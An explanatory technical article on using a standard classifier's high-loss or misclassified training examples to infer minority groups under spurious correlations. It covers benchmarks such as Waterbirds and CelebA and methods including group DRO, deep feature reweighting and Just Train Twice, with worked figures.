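# Using a Standard Model's High-Loss Examples to Find Minority Groups, and When This Works

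## Groups, spurious attributes and worst-group accuracy

Loss-based group inference is a family of machine-learning techniques for finding under-represented groups of examples in a dataset that doesn't label those groups. The techniques apply to classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples with class labels to sort inputs such as photographs or sentences into classes. A classifier often learns to rely on a pattern that holds for most of its training data but not the rest, and its mistakes then cluster among the exceptions. Researchers use those mistakes to identify the exceptions, then retrain the classifier on data in which the pattern no longer helps.

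### Standard training and the Waterbirds images

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM). A loss function scores the model's output on each training example, low for a confident right answer and high for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average score as low as possible:

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is an input and yᵢ is its label. The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when this probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Every example has the same weight in the average, so a model can do badly on a rare kind of example with little effect on its overall score.

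Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background.

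The background is a spurious attribute because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label describes. The bird itself is the core feature. A group consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. Within each class, the attribute agrees with the label in the majority group and disagrees with it in the minority group. The table gives the size of each group, along with test accuracies for an ERM model reported in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), a paper whose own method gives extra weight to a first model's training errors.

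| Group | Training images | Share of training set | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, assign the same four sizes to the groups differently. Only the assignment above fits the 95% rule and the count of 56 waterbirds on land that Sagawa and colleagues give.

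The four accuracies average 97.3% when weighted by each group's share of the training set. Worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 72.6%. This figure depends heavily on training time and settings. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% from an ERM network trained until it fitted every training image, while Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9% for theirs. Comparisons between methods are therefore safest when the results come from the same paper.

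### Three kinds of imbalance and four more datasets

Group sizes can be unequal for different reasons. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat an input x as a combination of core features c and an attribute a, and use Bayes' rule to split the probability of a label into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

The core factor, on the left, stays the same between training and test. A spurious correlation inflates the attribute factor, in the middle, because a occurs far more often with the label y than it does overall. The model then predicts y too confidently when a is present. Attribute imbalance also affects the middle factor, but in this case one value of the attribute is much rarer than another, and the model's predictions are less confident when the rare value appears. Class imbalance affects P(y) and biases the model toward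 the common class. Yang and colleagues find all three in Waterbirds, where 77% of the training images show landbirds.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, 162,770 of them for training, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender is the spurious attribute. Blond women make up 14% of the data and blond men about 1%. Yang and colleagues class the dataset as having both a spurious correlation and a class imbalance. Among people without blond hair, women (44% of the data) slightly outnumber men (41%), but Liu and colleagues still call these women a minority group because their gender goes against the pattern. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, recognize a minority group only among the blonds, which better fits a definition that includes size.

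MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to predict whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which correlates with the contradiction label because of how crowdworkers wrote the examples. Sagawa and colleagues treat this as a spurious correlation, but Yang and colleagues classify the dataset only under attribute imbalance.

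The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The attributes are mentions of eight demographic identities, including female, Muslim and Black. Each identity defines two groups, the toxic comments that mention it and the non-toxic comments that mention it. A comment can mention several identities, so the sixteen groups overlap. Both the attributes and the classes are imbalanced.

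*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious attributes. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The attributes are the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of the other, so both agree in 90.25% of the training images, exactly one agrees in 9.5%, and neither agrees in 0.25%. The supplement to the published version (2023) lists 4,000 training images per class, so both attributes are misleading in about ten images per class. The classes are equal in size, so the imbalance comes from the spurious correlations alone. Because the images are composites, an experimenter can change one attribute and keep everything else the same, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does by swapping only the background.

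### Two methods that use group labels

Methods without group labels need something to measure themselves against, and two methods that do use the labels usually serve. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) changes what training minimizes. In place of the average loss over all examples, it takes the average loss within each group and minimizes the largest of these:

minimize over θ: max over groups g of L(g; θ)

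where L(g; θ) is the average loss over the training examples in group g. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, then updates the model on each example in proportion to the weight of that example's group. The 56 waterbirds on land can thus count for more than the 3,498 landbirds on land for as long as the model does worse on them.

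Group DRO works only if the network cannot fit its training data perfectly. A large network can drive the loss to nearly zero on every training example, which leaves no high-loss group for the method to act on. When Sagawa and colleagues trained models to that point on CelebA, ERM and group DRO both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, group DRO reached 88.3% and ERM 25.0%.

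They also tried a simpler remedy, drawing training examples from each group with equal probability. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this came within a few points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and far below group DRO's 77.7%, because some groups are harder to learn than others even in equal numbers.

Deep feature reweighting, the other method used for comparison, leaves most of the ERM model unchanged. The early layers of a neural network turn an input into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer adds these up with different weights to score each class. To find out which part was at fault, Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on the usual Waterbirds images, with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, and tested it on the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background. It scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network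 trained on grey backgrounds. So the network had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

The method follows from that result. First, train a network by ERM on all the training data. Next, take a held-out set, meaning labelled examples that played no part in the first training, and cut every group in it down to the size of the smallest. Then freeze the features and fit a new last layer to this balanced set, which Kirichenko and colleagues call the reweighting set. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights. Their worst-group test accuracies, beside published figures for group DRO, are these:

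| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

The gain came with a drop in average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds. In the Waterbirds and CivilComments rows, a method that needs little compute and uses group labels only on held-out data does better than group DRO, which Liu and colleagues describe as an upper bound on what to expect without group labels on the training data.

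Retraining the last layer can help only if the frozen features still contain the attributes that define the label. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by using features from every layer. The benefit of retraining also depends on the kind of imbalance. When Yang and colleagues rebalanced only the classifier on top of fixed features, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlation and 11.9 on those dominated by class imbalance, but it did not rise under attribute imbalance.

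### Missing group labels and the inference from loss

Both methods require labels for the spurious attribute. Liu and colleagues point out that, for CivilComments, annotators would have to check every comment for every identity. Deep feature reweighting reduces this work because it needs group labels only on the held-out set, but somebody must still know which attribute to look for.

Often nobody knows the spurious attribute in advance, so nobody can label the groups. Li and colleagues discovered one in ImageNet, the most popular benchmark for image classifiers. Many training images of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. None of the carton images in the validation set has one, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, recognized only 48% of them, compared with 76% of validation images overall. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation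 image, the network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

Group inference means guessing each example's group when no group labels exist. Loss-based group inference relies on the idea that, within a class, the examples on which an ERM model has the highest loss tend to come from the minority group, so a set chosen by loss can be used in place of one chosen by group label. This idea combines two claims. The first is that minority examples are more common among high-loss examples than in the class as a whole. The second, which can be false even when the first is true, is that the difference is large enough to build a reweighting set that improves worst-group accuracy.

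Precision is the share of the selected examples that belong to the target group, and recall is the share of the target group that the selection contains. Liu and colleagues also use enrichment, which is precision divided by the group's share of the training data. Suppose a method selects 200 Waterbirds training images, and 42 of them show waterbirds on land. Recall is 42 out of 56, or 75%, and precision is 21%. This is an eighteenfold enrichment, even though most of the selected images come from other groups. If another 100 of the selected images show landbirds on water, precision for the two minority groups together is 71%, and recall is 59%. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the target is the worst group or all minority examples.

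Higher precision is also not always better for retraining. A selection with perfect precision for the two minority groups would contain only landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. A last layer fitted to it could classify every image by its background, predicting landbird for water and waterbird for land. A useful reweighting set also needs majority examples, in proportions that make the background uninformative about the label, and enough images from each group to fit a classifier.

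## Why minority examples have higher loss

Minority examples tend to have higher loss than majority examples of the same class. A linear model with two inputs is enough to show why, and looking more closely at how networks train shows when the difference disappears.

### A model with two inputs

Give the two classes the labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let the spurious attribute a take the same two values, so that a = y in the majority groups and a = −y in the minority groups. Suppose also that the core feature reveals the label perfectly. The model's output is then

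f = c·y + s·a

where c measures how much the model relies on the core feature and s how much it relies on the spurious attribute. The margin of an example is y·f, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. It equals c + s for majority examples and c − s for minority examples. With two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)).

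| Reliance | Majority margin | Majority loss | Minority margin | Minority loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1, s = 2 | 3 | 0.05 | −1 | 1.31 |
| c = 2, s = 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.31 |

In the first row, the model relies mostly on the spurious attribute and misclassifies every minority example. In the second row, it classifies every example correctly, so a search for errors would find nothing. The minority loss is still six times the majority loss, so ranking the examples by loss separates the groups, as it does for any positive s. If s is zero, the losses are equal and contain no information about the attribute.

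Real examples also differ within a group. If each margin in the second row varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, a randomly chosen minority example has a higher loss than a randomly chosen majority example 92% of the time. If s is 0.25 instead of 1, this falls to 64%. Ranking by loss therefore separates the groups well only when the difference between their average margins, 2s, is large compared with the spread within each group.

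### Why training favors the spurious attribute

The core feature in this model perfectly predicts the label, so it isn't obvious why training should produce a large s. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones. *Position* (2026) summarizes evidence that networks first learn how the classes differ in their average inputs, then how the inputs vary together, and only later more complicated statistics.

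*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each image. One class had a 0 and a car, the other a 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Larger networks, regularization and ensembles didn't change this. The 2026 paper qualifies the result with an analysis of the networks' strongest spectral components, which shows that the networks do generally learn something from the photographs. That fits Kirichenko and colleagues' result for birds on grey backgrounds.

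Why networks favor simple patterns is less settled. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and its exceptions. A rule based on the background is short but leaves exceptions. The list of exceptions grows with the dataset, while a more complex rule only has to be described once, so more data can move a network from a shortcut to the core feature. Another possibility, raised in *Position*, is that networks favor patterns that are frequent in the training data, and that these happen to be simple.

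Strength and frequency both matter in a theorem by Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. Let α be the share of training examples in the majority groups, and let β^c and β^s be the strengths of the core and spurious features. Theorem 1 applies when

β^s(2α − 1) > β^c

Under this condition, for a period at the start of training, the expected margin is positive for majority examples and negative for minority examples. The corresponding loss is below log 2 (about 0.69) for the majority and above it for the minority. A model that gives both classes equal probability has a loss of log 2, which is roughly where training starts.

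The two-input model shows where the theorem's condition comes from. Its inputs are √β^c·y and √β^s·a, and both weights start at zero. Each training example pulls the output toward its own label with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This force is one half for every example at the start. All the examples pull the core weight in the same direction, so c grows at a rate of β^c/2. A share α of them pulls the spurious weight one way and a share 1 − α pulls it the other way, which leaves a net share of 2α − 1, so s grows at a rate of β^s(2α − 1)/2. The minority margin, c − s, falls if s grows faster than c, which is the condition in the theorem.

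For α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, 2α − 1 is 0.9, and the spurious feature has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. For α = 0.6 it has to be five times as strong. Suppose it is twice as strong, with β^c = 1 and β^s = 2:

| Majority share | Initial rate of change of majority margin | Initial rate of change of minority margin |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.95 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

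When α is 0.95, the minority loss rises while the majority loss falls. When α is 0.6, the condition fails and both losses fall, but the majority loss falls faster. A gap in loss therefore opens whenever α is above one half. The condition determines whether the model's predictions on minority examples initially move toward the wrong answer.

The theorem describes a highly idealized network. Fazla and Hashemi work in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide and trains like a linear model with fixed features. They assume that separate sets of parameters process the core and spurious features, and that outputs average zero over random initializations. They also use a spiked covariance model of the data, in which each feature varies along a single direction, with the same strength in every example. The theorem does not specify how long the early period lasts, and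 it concerns margins averaged over initializations, so an individual example in a given network may behave differently.

In a second version, each example has its own strengths. The loss of a minority example k then rises at the start only if

β_k^s·S^s > β_k^c·S^c

where S^c is the sum of the core strengths of all examples, and S^s is the sum of the spurious strengths in the majority minus the sum in the minority. A waterbird that fills the frame in front of an indistinct patch of land can have a falling loss from the first step. A majority image in which both bird and background are faint barely moves from log 2, and its loss can end up higher than that waterbird's. This is one way in which a ranking by loss goes wrong even when the theorem's condition holds on average.

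Fazla and Hashemi also provide some experimental support. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tracked its average output for landbirds on land when given the whole image, only the bird, or only the background. The output for the background converged much faster than the output for the bird. They conclude that a single loss score mostly reflects the background, and they propose a two-part score instead. They also tested a linear model on synthetic data and report that the minority losses behaved differently depending on whether the condition held. But the inputs were β^c·y and β^s·a, without the square roots, so the derivation above gives a condition on the squares of the strengths. For α = 0.6, this puts the threshold at a strength ratio of 2.2 rather than 5. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the trade-off between strength and frequency than for the exact threshold.

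An older theorem takes account of how many examples each class has. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyze a wide two-layer network in its first training steps. The core feature pushes the output toward the right class in proportion to the size of that class. A background pushes it toward the class in which that background is more common, in proportion to the difference between the two counts. Both effects also scale with the squared magnitude of the feature. If the magnitudes are equal, the Waterbirds counts give these relative margins:

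| Group | Push from bird | Push from background | Relative margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 3,682 | 3,442 | 7,124 |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 3,682 | −873 | 2,809 |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 1,113 | 873 | 1,986 |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 1,113 | −3,442 | −2,329 |

Within each class, the minority group has the smaller margin and so the higher loss. This order doesn't always hold across classes, because landbirds on water, a minority group, have a larger margin than waterbirds on water, a majority group. When one class is much bigger than the other, ranking losses within each class is therefore safer than ranking them over the whole dataset.

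### Why the gap closes on training data

An example's pull weakens as the model gets it right. With c = 1 and s = 2 again, and 95% of the examples in the majority, a majority example has a pull of 0.05 and a minority example 0.73. Multiplied by the groups' shares of the data, these come to 0.045 and 0.037. The opposing pulls on the spurious weight nearly cancel, while both groups still pull the core weight upward. If the model had only these two inputs, it would eventually rely on the core feature and classify both groups correctly.

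A photograph also contains details that appear in no other photograph, and a large network can use them to memorize its label. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compares training with and without such details. In its synthetic data, the spurious attribute agreed with the label 90% of the time and was scaled up fivefold so that the model would learn it first. When the inputs contained only the spurious attribute and the core feature, a model trained with ERM learned the spurious attribute, then shifted to the core feature and did well on new minority examples. When each input also had its own random noise, the model used the noise to memorize the minority examples. Its training loss reached zero, which left no training signal for learning the core feature.

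They also prove a version of this for a linear model, in the limit as the dataset grows and the penalty on the weights shrinks to zero. The noise must have enough dimensions to make each example distinctive, and the spurious feature must be strong enough for the model to learn it first. Accuracy on the training data then approaches 100%, but predictions for new examples come to depend on the spurious attribute alone. In this limit, the model misclassifies exactly the minority examples in held-out data, but its errors on the training data can't be used to identify groups.

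The two-input model can represent memorization as a third term in the margin of each training example. With c = 1 and s = 2, a term of 4 raises a minority example's margin from −1 to 3 and lowers its loss from 1.31 to 0.05, the same as for the majority. A new minority example doesn't have this term, so its loss is still 1.31. Memorization closes the gap on the training data but not on held-out data because it improves the fit to particular images without changing the model's predictions on similar ones.

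Several studies find signs of this in real networks. Bayat and colleagues estimated the self-influence of Waterbirds images, which is how much training on an image raises the predicted probability of its correct label. Under ERM, self-influence was higher in the minority groups. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) switched off up to three channels, chosen by the size of their gradients, in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. This changed training accuracy by as much as 11.96 points in a minority group (22 of the 184 landbirds on water) but by at most 2.15 points in a majority group. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable, as one would expect if these channels mainly store individual training images. However, the network had not fitted all of its minority examples. Its training accuracy was 47.8% on landbirds on water and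 69.6% on waterbirds on land, still clearly below the majority groups.

On CelebA, *FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) removed channels one at a time until the prediction for a chosen image changed, while trying to preserve the predictions for other images. It did this for 100 blond men, the minority group, and 100 people from the other groups. Predictions for the blond men generally changed after fewer removals. In about 75% of cases, removing the channels tied to one of these men also raised worst-group accuracy on the test set. This is more direct evidence that memorization hurts accuracy on new minority examples, although it comes from a single dataset.

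### Perturbing a converged model

If a network fits minority images through their individual details, its predictions for them may be fragile. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) tested this in August 2026 on a ResNet-50 trained to convergence on Waterbirds. The test runs each training image through the network with and without a Gaussian blur, whose kernel is 21 pixels wide (about a tenth of the image width), and flags the image if the predicted class changes. It needs no group labels, early checkpoint or cutoff on a continuous score.

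| Group | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 1,057 | 3.5% |

Of the 462 flagged images, 169 belonged to the minority groups, giving a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. That precision is about seven times the minority groups' share of the training set. Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network, drawing equally from the four sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used true group labels.

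Part of the remaining difference may come from the balance of the retraining data. About half of the flagged waterbirds are on land, but hardly any of the unflagged ones are. With equal sampling from the two sets, roughly 26% of the waterbirds in the retraining data are on land and about 18% of the landbirds are on water. Both shares are far above the original 5%, but the background still predicts the label. Accuracy rose by 23.5 points on waterbirds on land, but by only 3.2 on landbirds on water.

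Kumar used one dataset and one random seed, did not try other blur widths, and made no matched comparison with published methods. Memorization may also not be the right explanation. Blurring removes fine detail from the bird but leaves the color and coarse structure of the background. A network that correctly recognized a waterbird on land from its beak or feathers would also change its prediction once the blur removed them, even if it had memorized nothing. The test may therefore work less well for a shortcut that depends on fine detail.

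### When to read the loss

Loss helps identify minority examples early in training, under strong regularization, and on held-out data. Sagawa and colleagues measured the worst-group accuracy of ERM models in conditions that correspond to all three. Each cell in the table gives training accuracy, then test accuracy.

| Dataset | Trained to convergence | Strong weight penalty | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
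| Waterbirds | 100.0% / 60.0% | 35.7% / 21.3% | 7.1% / 6.7% |
| CelebA | 99.9% / 41.1% | 40.4% / 37.8% | 14.2% / 25.0% |
| MultiNLI | 99.9% / 65.7% | not reported | 78.6% / 66.0% |

Early in training, the network has learned the shortcut but has not yet memorized the exceptions. The timing depends on the network. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues separated the groups after one or two passes through the data with a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars, but used the eighth pass with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on a subset of ImageNet. Methods that use this period therefore have to choose a point in training, such as the stopping epoch in Just Train Twice. Errors distinguish the groups much less sharply on MultiNLI than on the image datasets, because the early-stopped model already classified 78.6% of the worst group's training examples correctly, compared with 91.5% of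 all training examples.

Strong regularization keeps the network from memorizing its training examples, however long it trains. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its default value. The model then classified 97.6% of the training images correctly, but only 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land, the worst group. By these figures, 36 of its roughly 115 errors were waterbirds on land. Selecting the errors would therefore find this group with a precision of about 31%, roughly 27 times the group's share of the training set.

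Held-out losses can still help find minority examples after the network has converged. The converged models in the table fitted nearly every training example in the worst group but misclassified 34% to 59% of its test examples. Ghaznavi and colleagues ranked held-out examples by the losses of fully trained models on Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that the minority share grew as they narrowed the selection to the highest losses. Bayat and colleagues trained two networks, each on a random half of the training set, and used each to score the half it had not seen. This gave every training example a held-out prediction without setting data aside permanently.

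## Retraining on a first model's training errors

The earliest methods to use high loss in place of group labels changed the training objective so that a model gives extra weight to whichever examples it is currently doing badly on. Later methods used a separate model to find minority examples in advance. The simplest of these, Just Train Twice, retrains on that model's errors.

### Worst-case loss over unknown groups

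Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services such as speech recognizers. People with minority accents get worse results, stop using the service and so disappear from its future training data. Nobody in this setting knows the groups, only that each makes up at least a share α of the data. The method considers every reweighting Q of the data P within a certain distance r, and minimizes the highest average loss that any of them produces:

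minimize over θ: max over Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ(x, y; θ)], with r = (1/α − 1)²

D is the chi-square divergence, the average squared difference between the new weights and 1. The radius r is large enough for Q to put all its weight on any one group, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss of the worst group. An equivalent form of the same quantity is

min over η of C·√E[(ℓ − η)₊²] + η

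where (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't, and C is a constant that grows as α shrinks. Examples with a loss below the best η drop out of the objective altogether.

The bound is tight when all members of a group have the same loss. It is loose when a group that does well on average has a few difficult examples, because the method then focuses on those examples instead of the worst group. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that outliers can look just like a minority group. In their simulated test of a text autocomplete system, based on feedback from 1,000 crowdworkers, median satisfaction among users of African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5.

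Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a simpler objective of the same kind. It chooses a weight qᵢ for each of the n training examples:

CVaR_α(θ) = max over q of Σᵢ qᵢ·ℓᵢ, where the weights add up to 1 and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/(αn)

Because of the cap, the maximum puts equal weight on the αn examples with the highest losses and none on the others, so CVaR is the average loss of the worst α-fraction of the data. Equal weights on the members of any group with at least αn examples also respect the cap, so CVaR is again an upper bound on that group's loss. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, made the objective practical for large datasets by applying it within each small random batch, so that in effect the model learns only from the highest losses in the batch. They proved that, for convex losses, the resulting error shrinks as batches grow,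 and they found it negligible in experiments with batches as small as ten.

### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) used a second network to find the minority examples. The researchers had tracked the losses of networks trained on datasets such as Colored MNIST, where most images of a given handwritten digit share a color. The loss on majority examples fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on minority examples rose at first and began to fall only after that.

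Their method trains two networks side by side. One is deliberately biased, using a loss called generalized cross-entropy:

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, so examples that the network gets wrong have less influence. In the previous section's two-input model, with c = 1, s = 2 and a 95% majority, the majority's and minority's opposing pulls on the spurious weight were 0.045 and 0.037, which nearly cancelled. With q = 0.7, they become 0.044 and 0.015, so the network goes on increasing its reliance on the spurious attribute.

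The other network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has the weight

W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D)

where ℓ_B is its loss under the biased network and ℓ_D its loss under the network in training. Suppose the biased network has c = 1 and s = 2, and the other has c = 2 and s = 1. A majority example has a loss of 0.05 under both, for a weight of 0.5. A minority example has losses of 1.31 and 0.31, for a weight of 0.81.

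When 99% of the Colored MNIST training images followed the color pattern, this method raised accuracy on a test set without the pattern from 50.3% to 74.0%. The improvement required deliberately biasing the first network. When both networks were trained with ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than ERM, because the first network had partly learned the digits too.

### Just Train Twice

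Liu and colleagues dropped both the special loss and the side-by-side training in 2021. Just Train Twice (JTT) has four steps:

1. Train a model by ERM for T epochs (passes through the data).
2. Collect the error set E, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a final model on the new set by ERM.

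The last two steps amount to minimizing

λ·Σ_{i in E} ℓᵢ + Σ_{i not in E} ℓᵢ

With λ = 1, this is ERM. Stopping after T epochs keeps the first model from memorizing the minority examples, which would empty the error set. Liu and colleagues chose T = 60 and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 on CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 on both text datasets. They used a validation set with group labels to choose these values, as they did for the settings of every other method in their comparison. The table gives worst-group test accuracies.

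| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Average accuracy falls, most of all on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%. The method remains a standard reference point. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on data from changing sources, describes it alongside deep feature reweighting.

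### The contents of the error sets

Liu and colleagues used the training set's group labels, which JTT does not use, to check which examples it had selected. They focused on the group with the lowest ERM test accuracy. The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training set | Recall | Precision | Error set as share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
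| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | about 5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with negation | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments mentioning Christians | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | about 11% |

Recall of the worst group is high, but at least four-fifths of each error set comes from other groups. On MultiNLI, the first model misclassified almost a third of the training data. A random selection of that size would have a recall of about 30%, so the error set's recall is only about twice what chance would give.

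The enrichment of each group shows which groups the rest of the selected examples come from. Liu and colleagues report the enrichments in the table below for Waterbirds, and the approximate number of selected images follows from them. The last column gives each group's approximate size in the new training set when λ = 100.

| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in error set | Size after upweighting |
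|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 56 | 15.92× | 49 | 4,900 |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 184 | 6.97× | 68 | 6,900 |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 1,057 | 2.40× | 136 | 14,500 |
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 3,498 | 0.02× | 4 | 3,900 |

More than half of the images in the error set show waterbirds on water, a majority group. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so the first model is biased toward predicting landbird and makes errors on waterbirds against any background.

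The same thing happens on CelebA, where only 15% of the people are blond but they make up about 85% of the error set. The enrichment is 10.44 for blond men and 5.42 for blond women, who are a majority group. For people without blond hair, Liu and colleagues list 0.32 for men and 0.01 for women, but these two values are probably swapped. Switching them brings the groups' shares of the error set closer to a total of 100% and gives the higher enrichment to non-blond women, on whom ERM has lower test accuracy than on non-blond men.

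On CivilComments, the error set hardly depends on demographic identity. The enrichment is between 8.48 and 8.58 for all eight groups of toxic comments, and below 0.1 for all eight groups of non-toxic ones. By these figures, the first model misclassified about 96% of the toxic comments that mention an identity and at most about 1% of the non-toxic ones, so it must have labelled nearly everything non-toxic. With six copies of each error, the error set makes up about 43% of the new training data, and the two classes become roughly equal in size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the classes alone does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. JTT's gain on CivilComments is therefore weak evidence that it can find groups within a class.

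On MultiNLI, the enrichments range from 2.2 for the worst group to 0.19 for contradictions with a negation word, the only group where the negation shortcut gives the right answer. The other four groups are between 0.73 and 1.35. The first model's errors therefore mostly reflect the difficulty of the task, which fits JTT's small gain on this dataset.

### How a selection with low precision can help

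The final model depends on the balance of the training data after upweighting, not on the purity of the error set. In the original Waterbirds data, 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds have a water background. The approximate sizes above give 75% and 64% after upweighting. A model would then gain very little by relying on the background, even though fewer than one in five of the upweighted images belong to the worst group.

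The 136 waterbirds on water in the error set contribute to this balance. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the set's precision rose, but worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. If λ stays at 100, only about 18% of the waterbirds in the new training set are on water, compared with 64% of the landbirds, so the background again predicts the label, but in the opposite direction. Removing these images also reduces waterbirds from about 64% of the training set to 36%, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the background from that of class balance.

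Liu and colleagues also tried upweighting only the true minority examples, all of them, which is equivalent to group inference with perfect precision and recall. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, better than ERM but far below JTT. Kumar argues that recall matters more than precision because upweighting a majority example does little harm. On Waterbirds, some of the upweighted majority examples are useful.

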